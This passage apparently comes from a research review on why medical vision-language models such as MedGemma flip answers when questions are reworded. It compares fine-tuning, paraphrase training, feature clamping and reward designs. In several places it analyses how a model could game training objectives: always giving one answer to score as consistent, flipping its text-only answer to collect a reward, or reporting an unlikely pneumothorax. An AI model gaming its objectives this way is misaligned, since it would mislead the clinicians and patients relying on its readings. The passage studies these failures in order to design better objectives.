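Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that text shortcuts are the easiest way to stop flips, and that tuning more layers gives a model more capacity to learn them. Their description of the training in this study mentions the symmetric KL loss but no accuracy term. Without one, the loss would not have penalized the models for ignoring the X-ray. It seems unlikely that they left the term out, though, because PSF-Med reports accuracies of 84% to 90% for the tuned MedGemma models on MIMIC-CXR, and the earlier model trained without it had collapsed.

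LLaVA-Rad doesn't fit the explanation. The same kind of tuning made it more responsive to the X-ray on both PadChest and MIMIC-CXR, but less consistent on PadChest and more consistent on MIMIC-CXR. Responding to the X-ray didn't help on PadChest, where the X-ray changed 257 of the tuned model's answers and only 3 of the new answers were right.

Tuning a few layers also seems to improve accuracy. These are PSF-Med's results for MedGemma.

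| Version | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.3% | 59.0% | 57.2% |
| 5 layers tuned | 89.9% | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| 34 layers tuned | 84.3% | 40.0% | 53.5% |

The 23-point gain on PadChest is hard to trust because the gain on the balanced PadChest set was only 3 points. If these figures also come from the scripts that set every reference answer to "yes", they measure how often each version answered "yes", not how well it read X-rays.

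In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested which parts of the X-ray mattered to the tuned models by covering each of 256 patches in turn and measuring how far the model's preference for its answer fell. In all three versions of MedGemma, the patches with the most attention tended to matter slightly less than the others, with correlations of −0.10 for the original, −0.05 with 5 tuned layers and −0.17 with 34. The version with all 34 layers tuned depended least on having an X-ray, but it was slightly better at using the right part of it, with 18.0% of the measured effect falling inside the radiologists' boxes, up from 14.8%.

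### Training on reworded questions

If a model learns to answer every wording of a question correctly, its answers will also agree with each other. *RoParQ* (2025) applied this idea to multiple-choice questions, with two rewordings of each. It trained three small models to restate the question, write a paraphrase, check that the same option was still correct, and give an answer.

Its score, XParaCon, starts with a model's accuracy on each of the three wordings of a question, measured over eight orders of the answer options. The evaluator takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averages it over all questions to get s, and calculates

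XParaCon = −log₂ s

A higher score is better, and an increase of 1 means s has halved. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 2.186 to 2.629, so s fell by about a quarter, from 0.220 to 0.162. Accuracy rose slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8%. On maths questions, the score rose from 1.924 to 2.316, but accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

XParaCon has the same weakness as a pure consistency loss. If the eight orders are the same for every wording, a model that always chooses the first option has the same accuracy on all three wordings, so its s is zero and its score is infinite.

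Llama's improvement also comes partly from how the test was built. It includes only questions that the untuned Llama got right in all eight orders under one or two of the three wordings. This guarantees Llama a low starting score, which almost any change to the model would tend to raise. The other two models, whose mistakes played no part in the selection, improved less, with s falling by 12% for Mistral 7B and 5% for Qwen3 4B. The tuned models also received a new prompt that asked for a paraphrase. The prompt alone may explain some of the gain, but the study has no results for untuned models with that prompt.

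In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment on OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. Its developers had fine-tuned it on one instruction per task. Li and colleagues trained one copy on paraphrased instructions with the correct movements, and another for just as long on the original instructions. The table shows how often the simulated robot completed its task.

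| Extra training | Original instruction | Paraphrase | Paraphrase kept out of training | Another task's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |
| Original instructions | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | – |

The penalty for rewording disappeared because of the paraphrases rather than the extra training time. The last column shows that the robot still followed its instructions, since when it was given the instruction for a different task, it almost never completed the intended one. Adding a symmetric KL loss brought no measurable further benefit. One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 test paraphrases changed the task, but excluding them made little difference to the results.

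A robot that made the same movements whatever the instruction would fail most of its tasks, so training on correct movements discourages constant output much more strongly than training on correct answers to yes/no questions does. The experiment did not test whether the robot still depended on the camera image.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also reports that training made a model both more consistent and more accurate. The vision-language model scores how well a robot carries out an instruction, and its scores varied less across paraphrases after training.

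Rewarding a model only for agreement doesn't always make its answers worse. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded a text-only model for giving similar answers to paraphrased questions. It used no accuracy reward for long answers, yet it reports that their quality held up. It measured accuracy separately to check that the answers weren't consistent only because they were generic.

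### Switching off an internal feature

In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan tried to reduce answer flips without retraining the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a small number of active features. At layer 17 of MedGemma, about 77 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features are active for each token. Feature 3818 often changed when rewording a question flipped the answer.

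To test whether the feature contributed to the flips, the researchers took 158 cases and removed the change in the feature from the model's activity on the reworded question. On average, this undid 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no", and it restored the original answer in 23 cases. They then clamped the feature to zero for every question:

new activity = old activity − (strength of the feature × its direction)

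They compared this with rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" The results are for 4,407 MIMIC-CXR questions.

| Method | Any-flip rate | Accuracy | Unchanged with blank image | Changed after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Feature clamped | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% | 32.4% |
| Question rewritten | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% | 30.2% |
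| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 62.4% | 33.1% |
| Unrelated feature clamped | 15.4% | 78.1% | 66.3% | 30.9% |

Clamping feature 3818 reduced flips by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The model's answers also depended slightly more on the image, by both measures. The same pattern appeared on PadChest, where the any-flip rate fell from 42.4% to 33.8%. Stability and use of the image can therefore improve together, at least by a few points. The lower accuracy suggests that the model was responding to the image more often without interpreting it more accurately.

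The starting figures of 66.4% and 30.8% are identical to those PSF-Med reports for a different set of 2,499 questions. One pair may be a copying error, which casts some doubt on the size of the effect.

What the feature represents is also unclear. PSF-Med describes it as a response to formal language, with a strength of 0 to 50 for "Does this show X?" In their paper on tuning MedGemma, Sadanandan and Behzadan report a strength of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and conclude that the feature distinguishes questions about presence from questions about ruling something out. Clamping can work whichever description is right, but a developer who doesn't know what the feature represents couldn't predict which other questions clamping would affect.

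Rewriting the questions should have worked better than it did. If two wordings become the same standard question, the model receives identical input and should give identical answers. The remaining flips must come mostly from wordings that the software converted differently or left unchanged, as it did with 12% of questions.

### Rewarding answers that differ from the text-only answer

In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan propose a different fix that they have not tested. Their loss would reward consistency only when the model's answer with the X-ray differs from its text-only answer. They argue that this would make the model achieve consistency by using the image.

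This loss fails to reward many correct answers because they match the text-only answer. If 81% of the correct answers are "yes" and the model answers "yes" without an X-ray, a model that read every X-ray correctly would be rewarded on only 19% of questions. A model that always gave the opposite of its text-only answer would be rewarded on every question but be right on only 19%. In the researchers' PadChest results, the answers this loss would reward were right at most 26% of the time.

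Adding a reward for accuracy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a consistent answer that differs from the text-only answer earns another 0.5. If the text-only answer is "no" and the model, after reading the X-ray, puts the probability of a pneumothorax at 30%, then answering "no" earns 0.7 points on average, and consistently answering "yes" earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The model would therefore learn to report a pneumothorax that probably isn't there.

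A model could also earn the reward by changing its text-only answer. If it always said "no" without an X-ray and "yes" with one, every answer would earn the reward, whatever the X-rays showed. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found a similar problem when it rewarded a model for responding differently to an image and a masked copy. A completely black copy encouraged the model to attend to the image regardless of its content, and made it more likely to exploit the reward. Masking 60% to 80% of the image worked better.

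In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) came closer to a useful objective. They rewarded a model for a correct answer and added a bonus half as large if the answer changed when they replaced the image with a similar one that had a different recorded answer. Accuracy on 400 medical questions rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. But accuracy without any image rose more, from 34.5% to 50.8%, and the share of answers that stayed the same when they scrambled the image rose from 52% to 70%. The training and test questions also came from overlapping benchmarks, which could explain part of the gain.

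The choice of replacement images may have weakened the training. As Zafar and colleagues describe the search, a replacement image had to have a different recorded answer, but that answer could be to a different question. If the model was asked about an effusion, for example, the replacement could be an image whose recorded answer was "no" to a question about the heart, and that image might also show an effusion. Some pairs had a similarity score of 1.00, so the two images may have been the same. The model was also rewarded for any change of answer, whether the new answer was right or wrong.

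A better objective would use two X-rays, v and v′, with opposite correct answers, y and y′, to the same question. For each wording w, the loss would be

−ln P(y | v, w) − ln P(y′ | v′, w)

A model that ignores the X-ray gives "yes" the same probability p both times, so its loss is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is at least 1.39 for any p. A model that reads the X-ray perfectly has a loss close to zero. The objective doesn't use the text-only answer, so correct answers get full credit whether or not they match it. Developers could then add a consistency loss without encouraging the model to give a constant answer.

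The training would also need image changes that should not affect the answer, or the model might learn to react to any difference. *CPPO* (2026) uses both kinds of change. It compares a model's output on an image with its outputs on two edited copies, one that keeps the relevant information and one that loses it. For pneumothorax, the pairs should include patients with a chest tube but no pneumothorax, and patients with a pneumothorax but no chest tube, so that the model can't infer the answer from the tube.

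A drawback of balanced pairs is that the model learns to treat every finding as 50% likely before it processes the X-ray. A developer would then have to adjust its probabilities to the real base rate. In a clinic where 5% of patients have a pneumothorax, for example, this would lower a probability of 80% to 17%.
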